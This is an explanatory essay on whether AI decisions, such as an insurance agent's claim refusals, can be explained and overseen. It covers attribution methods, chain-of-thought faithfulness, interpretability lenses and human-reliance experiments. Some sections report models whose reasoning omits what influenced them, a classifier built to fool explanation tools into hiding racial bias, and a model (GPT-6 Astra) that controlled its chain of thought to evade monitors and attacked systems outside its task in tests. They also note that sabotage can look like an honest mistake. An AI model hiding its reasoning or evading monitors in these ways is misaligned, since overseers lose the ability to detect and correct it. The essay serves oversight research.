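Each *f* is a curve that a claims manager can look at. She might see that a third previous claim raises the score steeply but a fourth hardly raises it. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) consider this comparison strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

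Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data tables. Explainable boosting machines (a type of additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula that fits the data) were best at predicting quantities. No method was reliably best at sorting cases into two classes, and a table's characteristics gave little indication of which method would perform best. Deciding whether to pay a claim is a two-class problem, so an insurer would have to try several methods on its own data.

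Opaque models have improved too. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public ranking of models on 51 tables, which they picked by hand from 1,053. They use Elo ratings, a system that chess players know, in which

*chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))*

In an October ranking on the same 51 tables, *Thinking in Depth* (2026) rates the best model, which was pretrained on other data, at 1,883 and the best linear model at 1,033. With a gap of 850 points, the linear model should win fewer than one in a hundred comparisons between the two.

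Elo ratings count wins and ignore their size, so a model that was better by only one claim in ten thousand on every table would still get a huge lead. Linear models also aren't the strongest interpretable models.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) does measure the size of the gap. It changed the last step of an opaque pretrained model so that the prediction became a weighted vote of known cases:

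*prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ*

For the insurer, each *y* would be the outcome of an old claim (1 for refused, 0 for paid), and each weight *w* would be larger the more the old claim resembled the new one. On 55 tables, the three versions of this model were right in 82.8% to 82.9% of cases, compared with 83.3% for the best opaque version, so making the last step readable added about five mistakes per thousand cases.

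The manager could open the four or five old claims that counted most and judge whether they were really similar, but she couldn't see why the model treated them as similar, because an opaque network makes that comparison. So even a model that its developers call interpretable can leave part of a decision unexplained.

All these results concern data in tables. The manager would learn nothing from a curve for each pixel of a photograph or each letter of an invoice. Using an opaque model on tables is mostly a choice, which an institution can be asked to defend, but with pictures and free text the institution usually has to start with an opaque model and try to explain it afterwards.

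### Explaining an opaque model from outside

Feature attributions and counterfactuals both treat the model as a sealed box. Someone changes what goes in and observes what comes out.

SHAP, the attribution method mentioned earlier, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose a model refuses 10% of claims of a certain kind. If the invoice mentions corrosion, it refuses 30%. If the policy is new, it refuses 20%, and if both are true, 90%. SHAP works out what each fact adds in every possible order and takes the average:

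- Corrosion adds 20 points if it comes before the new policy and 70 if it comes after, so it gets 45.
- The new policy adds 10 points if it comes before corrosion and 60 if it comes after, so it gets 35.

The two numbers add up to the whole rise of 80 points, as the rule requires. But a manager who reads "corrosion: 45" will probably think that corrosion alone raises the chance of refusal to about 55%, when it raises it only to 30%. Most of the rise comes from the combination of the two facts, and the attribution splits that part between them, so the manager still doesn't know how the agent combines them to reach its decision.

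Attributions have also failed more direct tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers. The classifiers could no longer recognise anything, so maps of what they relied on should have changed completely. Some popular methods still produced much the same maps. Other methods passed, so the result is a reason to check each method before using it.

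Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), exploited a different weakness. LIME and SHAP test what a model would do without some fact by replacing it with other values, which creates artificial records. The researchers built a classifier that decided by race on real records and by an irrelevant feature on artificial ones. The explanations often attributed its decisions to the irrelevant feature. A vendor could do the same to hide how its model decides, and an insurer that had only the explanations would have trouble noticing.

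Counterfactuals are more faithful in a narrow sense. If engineers delete the word "corrosion" from the invoice, rerun the model and it pays the claim, then the word made a difference. But several counterfactuals can be true at once. The model might also have paid if the claim had been £50 smaller. The manager would be suspicious of the agent if she heard only about the £50, but would phone the plumber if she heard only about the corrosion.

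A language model usually picks its words partly at random and may decide differently on a second run with nothing changed, so the engineers would need many runs. If the agent refuses 80 times out of 100 with the word in the invoice and 30 times out of 100 without it, the word raises the chance of refusal by about 50 percentage points for this claim. The engineers would then know that the word affects the decision, but not how the agent interpreted it. They would also learn only about changes that somebody thought of trying.

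### What a model writes before it acts

A chain of thought looks like a way around all this, since the model seems to write out its reasons as it goes. To find out whether it does, researchers plant a reason of their own:

1. They ask the model a question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B.
3. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch.
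4. They read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

*acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers*

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, found that the reasoning a reader could see disclosed what had changed the model's answer in only 25% of cases for the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

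How often a model acknowledges using a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Lie to Me* also summarises a study that found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, much more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study tested only hints that invite a model to flatter the user. A single faithfulness score for a model would therefore mean very little.

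The gap between harmful and helpful hints should worry an insurer. The agent might have learned a shortcut that usually works, such as refusing customers who had an earlier claim refused. If it resembles DeepSeek-R1 in this respect, that is the kind of influence its reasoning would leave out. The manager would read a tidy argument about gradual damage that didn't mention the earlier refusal.

Other tests alter the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues, whose work *Lie to Me* also covers, cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is removed, the model didn't need that reasoning. A chain of thought can pass this test and still omit something important, because the test only measures whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. The hint test checks whether the model left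 out something that influenced its answer.

Hint tests have their own weaknesses. Someone has to decide what counts as mentioning a hint, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a work with the phrase "measuring faithfulness depends on how you measure" in its title. Researchers also know the true cause only because they planted it, and no one has planted anything in the customer's file. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* compares a model's thinking text with its final answer, which matters here because the manager may see only the answer.

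METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, responded to the early results by arguing in a post that chains of thought may be highly informative even when they are unfaithful. A model can follow an expert's hint without working anything out, so the hint need not appear in the text, but a scheme that takes ten steps is much harder to carry out without writing some of it down. On this view, a reader can trust a chain of thought more when the task is long and hard. But getting from "corrosion" to "slow leak" takes one short step, so the claims manager's case is the kind in which the text is least reliable.

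### A model whose reasoning became harder to monitor

Some companies run programs that read models' chains of thought and flag signs of misconduct. *Monitorability* is how well such monitoring can detect misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that monitorability was lower than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI found that Astra was better able to control what its chain of thought contains, and less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows more about what Astra can do than about what it normally does. In other tests, Astra followed safety and security restrictions better than Sol. OpenAI also saw no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to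 tasks that need little reasoning.

That limit is less comforting than it sounds, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. As models improve, more tasks will need little reasoning, and an insurance claim probably doesn't need much. OpenAI takes the results as a sign that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

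Even when a model writes out its reasoning openly, the cause of its behavior can remain unclear. In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes attacked systems outside its task. The institute couldn't tell how much the suspicion had influenced the attacks. A model that acts badly only because it has correctly recognized a simulation is less alarming than one that would do the same anyway, and the written reasoning alone doesn't show which kind of model Astra is.

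A model's design can also make its reasoning less readable. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of *looped transformers*, which send information through the same layers several times so that more of the work can happen before the model writes a word. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the reasoning steps. They weren't necessarily claiming that it had made Astra harder to monitor, and OpenAI is fairly sure that it isn't the cause of Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard.

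A company would have chosen this kind of opacity, presumably to save money or improve performance. The limits of human understanding would have little to do with it.

### Looking inside the model

If a model's own text doesn't reliably explain its decisions, researchers can try to read its internal computation directly. One attempt is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues described in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It translates the model's internal state into a list of words the model is ready to output, whether or not it ever outputs them.

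A language model processes text in layers, and the state at each layer is a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers calculate how a small change in *h* would alter the last layer, for the current word and all later ones, and average this over a thousand texts. The averages form a grid of numbers, *J*. Then

*word scores = W × J × h*

apart from some rescaling, where *W* is the model's own table for turning its last layer into words. The words with the highest scores are the readout.

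Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the text nor the answer, but it appears in the readout. When the researchers swapped the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, so the "spider" pattern was part of how the model got to 8.

They repeated this with 50 questions that need an unstated middle step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is impressive for a method that changes one idea inside a network. But in the other 30% to 46% of trials, the swap didn't produce the answer the researchers' account predicted, even though these were short factual questions with one known middle step.

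In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of options, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then started its reply for it with the option it had turned down. The model argued for that option in 88% of cases. Meanwhile, the readout contained a strong "BUT", which was much weaker when the reply began with the option the model preferred. The reasons stated in the answer looked sincere and showed no trace of this conflict.

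For the insurer, the lens might show the word "fraud" while the agent was writing about gradual damage. That would be useful to know, but the manager couldn't conclude that suspicion of fraud caused the refusal until engineers had altered the internal pattern linked to that word and seen the decision change. This requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an insurer that rents its model from a vendor normally lacks.

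Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. The lens lists concepts but not how they relate, so "pipe, old, sudden" could mean that an old pipe burst suddenly or that sudden damage made the pipe look old. It works best for concepts with a one-word name. Some readouts make no sense to anyone, including most of those from roughly the first third of the layers.

The lens also misses whatever a model does automatically. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with "French", the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic says in its summary that the readable part isn't involved in most of what a language model does. If an agent has refused so many corrosion claims in training that it now refuses them by habit, the lens might show nothing unusual. The researchers don't claim that the lens is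 sufficient for monitoring.

These results make it hard to maintain that a model's decisions are impossible to explain in principle. Engineers who have the model can record every number in a calculation, run it again and change any part, which no one can do with a human claims handler. They lack a way to turn those numbers into an account that is both short and true. Perhaps, as Rudin's objection to explanations implies, no short account of the whole model exists. But the manager only needs to know the deciding factor in one refusal, and nobody has shown that explaining it must always take longer than she has time to read.

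Oversight doesn't require complete knowledge of an AI agent, though Wood and Rebera may be right to call such systems essentially opaque. Engineers can sometimes identify what caused an agent's answer to a short, artificial question, but they can't yet do so reliably for a refusal based on a forty-page file.

### Long runs and several agents

Most research so far has studied a single answer to a single question, whereas the insurer's agent may take 40 steps to handle a claim. Suppose, generously, that engineers could correctly explain any single step 95% of the time and that their failures were independent. They would explain all 40 steps correctly for only about 13% of claims (0.95⁴⁰). Many steps hardly matter, so the real position may be better, but somebody has to find out which ones mattered.

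Early choices make a decision especially hard to explain. If the agent opens the customer's earlier claims before it looks at the photographs, those claims may bias it against the customer when it interprets the photographs. Each later step then looks reasonable given the one before. Even an accurate explanation of the letter's final sentence would miss the early choice that effectively decided the case.

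A complete log doesn't solve this. It might accurately record that the agent searched the policy for "burst pipe", found a clause that covers the claim, then searched for "gradual damage", found the exclusion and cited it. The manager still wouldn't know why the agent kept searching after it had found a reason to pay, which is what the customer would ask.

OpenAI similarly says that many highly destructive acts would be obvious to a monitor that sees only Astra's actions and not its reasoning text, but subtle misconduct would not. A model that does a task badly on purpose can leave the same record as one that made an honest mistake.

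Engineers can replay a run from a chosen step, with and without the earlier claims, and compare how often it ends in refusal. OpenAI did something similar before the release. It took old programming tasks, kept each conversation fixed up to the final turn, and had Astra write a new final turn while another model imitated the tools. Imitated tools may not behave like the real ones, though, and nobody can test every combination of 40 steps and dozens of documents.

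When several agents contribute to a decision, its causes can also be lost between them. Suppose the insurer uses one agent to read documents, another to apply the policy and a third to write letters. The plumber wrote "corroded, but burst overnight", but the reading agent passes on only "corroded pipe". The policy agent correctly finds that corrosion suggests gradual damage, and the letter agent explains the refusal clearly. If the manager asks the policy agent for its reasons, she will get a sound account of a decision based on the wrong facts. The reading agent caused the error by leaving out "but burst overnight", and a log of the agents' messages would not show the missing words.

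Raza and colleagues list accountability across whole runs, the origin of information from tools, and coordination between agents as the main gaps in transparency research. They propose a *Minimal Explanation Packet*, a standard file for each outcome with a summary of the plan, every tool's inputs and outputs, and digital fingerprints of the evidence. The fingerprints would let the manager confirm that the invoice in the file is the one the agent read. The packet would have made the missing words easier to find, because it would have put the original invoice and the shortened message side by side. It would be much better at recording a choice than at explaining it, and Raza and colleagues have not yet tested it in a working system.

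### What anyone can know about one action

The insurer can be nearly certain about some aspects of a single refusal but has to guess at others. Most of what it can know well depends on whether it saved the right records at the time.

| Part of the action | What the insurer can find out | How far it can trust this |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which documents and messages reached the agent | Very far, if it kept exact copies. But a document that the agent opened may have had no effect on the decision. |
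| Permissions | What the agent could and couldn't do that day | Very far, if a separate program enforced the limits. They don't explain why the agent chose one permitted action over another. |
| Tool calls | Every search, file and message, in order | Very far, if something other than the agent wrote the log. Subtle misconduct can still look like an honest mistake. |
| Stated reasons | The chain of thought, if the vendor provides it, and the reasons in the letter | Far enough to check them against the policy and the invoice. They are weak evidence of what caused the refusal, especially when the inference was short. |
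| Internal causes | How the decision changes when engineers alter one input over many runs and, with access to the model, some of the concepts active inside it | Fairly far for the one change they tested. Nobody can yet give a reliable account of the whole choice. |

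## Whether explanations help people catch a system's mistakes

In most experiments that tested them, explanations have not improved people's decisions, and in several they made people follow the system more often even when it was wrong. The insurer can't be sure why its agent refused a claim. It can attach a paragraph of reasons to every refusal, but this may not help the claims manager catch more bad refusals.

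### Four ways a review can end

*Appropriate reliance* means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The manager can fall short of it in two ways:

| | The manager follows the agent | The manager overrules the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is right | A sound decision stands | Under-reliance: she undoes a sound decision |
| The agent is wrong | Overreliance: the mistake goes through | She catches the mistake |

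Accuracy counts both the correct decisions a person accepts and the mistakes she catches, so it can rise even when she catches fewer mistakes. In an invented example, an agent decides 900 claims correctly and 100 wrongly. Without explanations, the manager accepts 765 of the correct decisions and catches 40 of the mistakes, so 805 final decisions are right. With explanations, she accepts 855 of the correct decisions but catches only 10 mistakes, so 865 are right. Accuracy rises by six percentage points, although she catches 75% fewer mistakes.

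A second number shows the problem:

*discernment = share of right outputs she follows − share of wrong outputs she follows*

Her discernment fell from 25 points without explanations (85% − 60%) to 5 points with them (95% − 90%). A manager who signs everything or decides by coin toss scores zero.

People can also rely on AI too little. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a fact-checking study in which people made poor use of an AI tool mainly because they overrated their own information. Anything that made them agree with the tool more often would have reduced that problem. When a system is right nine times out of ten, agreeing with it more often will usually raise average accuracy, so a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that explanations help people find errors.

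### What most experiments have found

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft found in 2021 that explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues as showing that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions beyond what people achieve with the prediction alone.

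*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with an AI system usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better. Providing an explanation made no significant difference. Combining the two did tend to improve performance when the people were better than the system to begin with, perhaps because they could tell when to ignore it.

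These averages mix good advice with bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) separated the two. In the study, 457 American clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The clinicians also saw predictions from models built to be systematically biased, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

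The explanations were heat maps laid over chest X-rays. For the biased predictions, they highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis. A clinician who read the map correctly could have spotted the problem, but few seem to have done so. Evidently, an explanation that exposes a fault is not enough if the reader has only seconds to look at it and little idea of what a sound explanation would look like.

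*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an October study of nurses' rosters, suggests that explanations can also fail by drawing attention away from the evidence. Participants welcomed the explanations, and four of them linked explanations to a greater willingness to act on the AI's advice. But participants did not accept significantly more of the advice, and they were no more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which they needed to judge the advice. For the claims manager, the equivalent would be reading the agent's paragraph instead of the plumber's invoice.

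### A field experiment on rejected ideas

The experiment closest to the manager's situation took place at MIT Solve, which runs contests for ventures with a social purpose. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 real submissions, producing 3,002 decisions. The screeners made some decisions without AI, some with an AI recommendation to pass or reject, and some with a recommendation and a written rationale.

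*The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier version of the study, describes the set-up in more detail. The submissions came from a contest on health equity, and GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, produced the recommendations. The screeners were 72 experts and 156 members of the contest's wider community. Each worked under two of the three conditions, assigned at random. The researchers stress that the rationales were plausible text and gave no real insight into how the model had reached its recommendation.

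The recommendations clearly influenced people. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post on the newest version, reports that agreement with the AI was 54% among screeners who couldn't see its recommendation and roughly 75% in both groups who could. Lane and colleagues reported a similar increase of 19 percentage points in 2025. The rationale seems to have made little difference to these averages.

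The researchers measured quality by comparing the screeners' decisions with those of expert evaluators. In 2025, they reported that both AI groups did better than people alone, and that adding a rationale to the recommendation brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newest version's conclusion that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not", which would mean that adding the reasons cancelled the benefit of the advice.

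The damage came mostly from GPT-4's advice to reject some submissions that the experts rated highly. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, said in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode 80% of these wrong rejections, while those who also read the rationale overrode 40%. Screeners who read the rationale therefore rejected 60% of these good submissions, compared with 20% for those who didn't.

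Ayoubi gave these figures orally, and they are presumably rounded. They also rest on few distinct submissions, since the contest had only 48. But they fit the written findings that Wright reports, in which narratives reduced "productive overrides" (cases where a person rightly rejects bad advice) and substantially increased the number of good ideas rejected.

According to Okoone, screeners who read the rationales also passed fewer ideas that the experts would have rejected. But the rationales seem to have made people more likely to reject ideas in general, without making them better at telling good ideas from bad ones. The researchers suggest that people give more weight to negative information, and that a ready-made case against an idea makes rejecting it easier to justify.

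They also think that pushing people towards caution might suit fraud detection or compliance checks, where a missed problem is costly. An insurer could take this as a reason to give its manager a rationale with every refusal. But refusing a claim is cautious only for the insurer. A customer who is wrongly refused is in the same position as the inventor with a good idea, and the rationale would make the manager less likely to overturn the refusal.

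In the earlier version, the effects were similar for experts and non-experts, but "expert" meant someone affiliated with MIT Solve as an employee, sponsor or reviewer. A specialist in a submission's subject might have been less affected. The experiment also treated the experts' ratings as the right answer, though nobody yet knows which ventures would have succeeded.

### Neutral wording was enough

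To test whether the persuasive style of the text was to blame, Marusich and colleagues varied it. They recruited 320 people online and asked half of them to predict whether a secondary-school student would pass a course, and the other half whether someone in census data earned more than a certain amount. Each participant saw a short table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. One group saw only these, while the others also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

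After six practice cases, everyone judged 20 more and learned after each one whether they had been right. The model was right about two thirds of the time for students and about three quarters for incomes.

The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy, but people followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The mildly persuasive style also increased reliance, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because people found it overdone. The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising with persuasiveness. An insurer may therefore not solve the problem by telling its vendor to remove persuasive language from the agent's reasons.

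An analysis the researchers had not planned suggests why accuracy stayed flat. When shown only the prediction, participants followed the model noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. When also shown an explanation, they followed it more in both cases, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions, and their discernment fell.

An experiment could easily miss this. If a model is right 70% of the time and people follow it five percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong, they gain 3.5 correct decisions per hundred and lose 1.5. Their accuracy rises by two points, which is hard to detect among 320 people, while the share of the model's mistakes they catch falls by five points.

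About 30% of participants who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the model, compared with about 23% in the two persuasive groups. This difference could be due to chance. Participants also took longer to decide when they saw the extremely persuasive text, and their decision times varied more.

The participants were not specialists and had little at stake. More importantly, they could check the explanations only against the table on the screen. An explanation might mention that a student had never failed a class, and participants could confirm that in the table, but they could not call the school. The experiment is a good test of whether prose changes people's minds, but it provides much weaker evidence about how explanations affect a manager who can open the policy and phone the plumber.

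### Reasons to agree and things to check

Explanations reduce overreliance in some experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 people, mostly using mazes. Participants had to find the right exit, and an AI system suggested one. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made no difference in easy ones, as earlier research would suggest. Solving a hard maze takes a long time, but if the explanation draws the suggested route, people can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall.

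Explanations that were hard to read lost this advantage, and people relied less on wrong answers when more money depended on being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the cost of checking against what they stand to gain. A simple version of the idea is that the manager will check a refusal if

*p × L > k*

where *p* is the chance, in her opinion, that the agent is wrong, *L* is what a mistake would cost her, and *k* is the cost of checking.

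Suppose she thinks that one refusal in 20 is wrong and that each wrong one takes 40 minutes of her time when the customer appeals. She then expects a check to save her two minutes on average, so if checking takes ten, she signs without checking. An explanation that cites the invoice line and the policy clause might cut the check to one minute, and then she checks. But if a fluent explanation convinces her that only one refusal in 100 is wrong, she expects a check to save only 24 seconds, and she signs without checking even though it would take just a minute.

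An explanation can be persuasive, making the system's output seem more likely to be right, or checkable, making it easier to find out whether the output is right. The same explanation can be both, which may be why experimental results differ so much.

The formula also fits Dell'Acqua's study of 181 recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications and did worse with the more accurate adviser. They had good reason to think that *p* was low, so they checked less, and the harm from checking less outweighed the benefit of better advice.

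*L* is the manager's loss, not the customer's. A wrongful refusal may take 40 minutes of her time, but it leaves the customer without a payout for the ceiling. Making the check easier helps, but if the insurer wants her to check as often as the customer would like, it also has to give her a reason to.

Lane's earlier analysis offers some support for the distinction. GPT-4 could recommend rejection on objective criteria, which concern facts a screener can verify, or on subjective ones, which call for judgement. Lane and colleagues found that adding a rationale made screeners follow the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but made no significant difference on objective ones. So the rationale influenced screeners where they had least to check it against.

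Mouse movements were consistent with this finding. Screeners who clicked more on an objective reason for rejection were more likely to override it, especially when they had a rationale to read. Clicking may not have caused the overrides, since someone who already disagrees has a reason to look for supporting evidence. Still, the pattern suggests that a written rationale can help people who treat it as a claim to test.

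*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong et al., 2025) tried to encourage that attitude by leaving explanations incomplete. Participants had to work out the rest themselves, and they relied less on wrong advice than people who had the full explanation. The manager's file could similarly give the clause and the invoice and leave her to decide whether the clause applies to the invoice.

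For the fallen ceiling, a persuasive note might read, "The condition of the pipework indicates long-term deterioration, and the policy excludes gradual damage." It sounds like a claims expert wrote it. A checkable note might read, "Invoice, line 3: 'pipe corroded'. Policy exclusion: slow leaks. No document gives the date the leak began." The second note is less well written and makes no argument, but it shows the reviewer that the date is missing, which is the reason to make the phone call that saved the claim.

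Neither note shows what caused the agent to refuse. The maze test also favors explanations, because whether a wall is present is a matter of fact. Much of an insurance claim is similarly factual, but a dispute over whether a repair was "reasonable" is closer to the subjective criteria on which Lane's screeners deferred to the AI.

### Whether better explanations would do better

Buijsman replies that the explanations tested in these studies explained very little. This objection applies fully to GPT-4's rationales, which the researchers themselves didn't regard as accounts of the model's reasoning. Nobody in Lane's experiment received a faithful explanation, so it can show only how plausible text affects reviewers.

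Some evidence suggests that understanding a model better isn't enough to help people catch its mistakes. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Martens and colleagues (2025), who used a language model to turn the numbers from SHAP, the attribution method, into short stories. People who read the stories did much better on objective questions about the model's reasoning than people who saw the raw numbers, but they agreed with the model about as often.

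Agreement rates don't show whether people made better decisions, so this result doesn't refute Buijsman, even though understanding improved and decisions appeared not to. A manager who used to overrule ten of her agent's sound refusals and now overrules ten bad ones instead agrees with the agent as often as before but makes much better decisions. To test Buijsman's claim, researchers would have to record which decisions people overruled.

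An experiment that could settle the matter would use reviewers who know the field and cases with known answers, including mistakes of the kind the system really makes. It would assign reviewers at random to one of these:

- the recommendation alone;
- the recommendation with filler text of the same length, to see what the mere presence of words does;
- a fluent rationale;
- an explanation that has already helped other people predict what the system will do in new cases;
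- a short list of evidence to check, with no account of the system's reasoning.

The requirement that people can predict what the system will do matters most, because it prevents anyone from deciding afterwards that a failed explanation wasn't a real one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that users of language models may see a reasoning trace, a summary of it or an explanation generated afterwards. A larger experiment could also test each of these.

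The experiment should measure the share of mistakes that reviewers catch and the share of sound decisions they leave alone. If people with the predictive explanation catch clearly more mistakes than people with the fluent rationale, without overturning more sound decisions, Buijsman is right that the poor quality of explanations was the problem. If they can predict the system but still miss just as many mistakes, a lack of understanding isn't what holds reviewers back. If the list of evidence works as well as the predictive explanation, an insurer can get most of the benefit without waiting for better ways to explain neural networks.

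Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 30% catch rate from a 20% one takes about 290 planted mistakes in each group. If each reviewer sees two among forty cases, that means about 145 reviewers per group, or 725 across all five groups. Giving each reviewer more mistakes would reduce the number of reviewers needed but, as Bainbridge warned, would make people distrust the system.

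It should also record whether people read the explanation. In an experiment by Alex Chan, participants used an AI system's risk predictions to decide on real loans of $10,000. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) reports Chan's finding that people avoid looking into an algorithm's rationale when it would make them morally uncomfortable. A manager who suspects that her agent treats customers in certain postcodes harshly may prefer not to open the explanation that would confirm it, and even an excellent explanation can't help her if she doesn't read it.

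### What trust should depend on

The manager should trust a refusal only as much as the agent is likely to be right about that kind of claim. Fluency is a poor guide to this, because a language model can write a wrong refusal as fluently as a correct one. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when they read its explanations.

People can also rely too much on AI answers that come without explanations. Spatola's participants received only bare answers, and they kept relying on a chatbot after its accuracy dropped. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes newer experiments in which Valerio Capraro and colleagues asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that the AI model nearly always got wrong. People working alone answered 27.5% correctly,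 while those who could consult the AI answered 9.2% correctly but were about two and a half times as confident.

The work is a preprint. Its questions were deliberately unfair to the AI, so the result doesn't show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people with access to it declined only 6%. Small rewards and penalties made participants more cautious but didn't remove the effect. This drop in declined answers is the most relevant finding for oversight, because reviewers who no longer notice that they don't know the answer have no reason to escalate.

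Explanations may do more to calibrate specialists' confidence than to improve their accuracy. Digital Health Insights reports a study in which explanations from a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, but brought their confidence closer to how often they were right. Marusich's lay participants showed no such improvement in calibration. The physicians presumably knew enough medicine to notice weak arguments, and became less sure when they did. This is useful if the organisation gives unsure physicians a way to get help.

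A more direct approach is to show people how reliable the system is. In a 2024 study, Marusich and a different group of colleagues found that people made better decisions when they saw a measure of the model's uncertainty than when they saw only its prediction. The insurer could put a similar measure next to each proposed refusal, such as "Staff overturned 22 of the last 60 refusals that depended on corrosion." The manager would then know to call the plumber about this refusal, however well the agent had written its reasons. If the figure for refusals over a missed deadline were 1 in 60, she could reasonably spend less time on those. These figures are useful only if somebody examined the refusals independently.

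## When a system should hand a case to a person

If staff overturned 22 of 60 corrosion refusals and 1 of 60 refusals over a missed deadline, the agent is wrong in about 37% of corrosion refusals and about 2% of deadline refusals. Whether a person should check either kind depends on how much harm a wrong refusal does, how much a review costs, and how often the reviewer would also get the claim wrong.

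### A threshold for review

The comparison needs four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the agent is wrong about this claim;
- *h*, the chance that the reviewer would be wrong about it;
- *L*, the loss from a wrong decision;
- *r*, the cost of a review.

If the agent decides alone, the average loss is *p × L*. If the reviewer decides, it is *h × L + r*. A review is worthwhile when the first is larger than the second, which means when

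*p > h + r/L*

Suppose a wrong refusal costs $2,000, a review costs $20, and the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time. The threshold is then 3% + 1% = 4%, so the agent should send the corrosion refusals to a reviewer and handle the deadline refusals itself. If a wrong refusal cost only $100, the threshold would be 3% + 20% = 23%, so a review would cost more than it saved even if the agent were wrong about one claim in five.

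The idea goes back to work Chow published in 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the model, in which a classifier incurs one loss for a wrong answer and another for declining to answer. It should decline when the expected loss from answering is higher than the loss from declining. If the loss from declining is a fifth of the loss from a mistake, a system choosing between yes and no should answer yes when it estimates the chance of yes at above 80%, answer no when the estimate is below 20%, and otherwise decline.

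Chow's penalty for declining is the same for every case, so the model cannot represent a reviewer who is good at some claims and bad at others. Adding *h* changes which claims the agent should hand over. If the agent has a 30% chance of being wrong about a claim and the reviewer has a 35% chance, the agent should keep the claim, however little the review costs.

The result also depends on whose loss *L* includes. If a wrongful refusal costs the insurer $100 and the customer $2,000, an insurer that counts only its own loss will use the 23% threshold for a claim that should have the 4% threshold. Wrong payments and wrong refusals also cost different amounts, so they need separate thresholds.

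### When the agent misjudges its own chance of error

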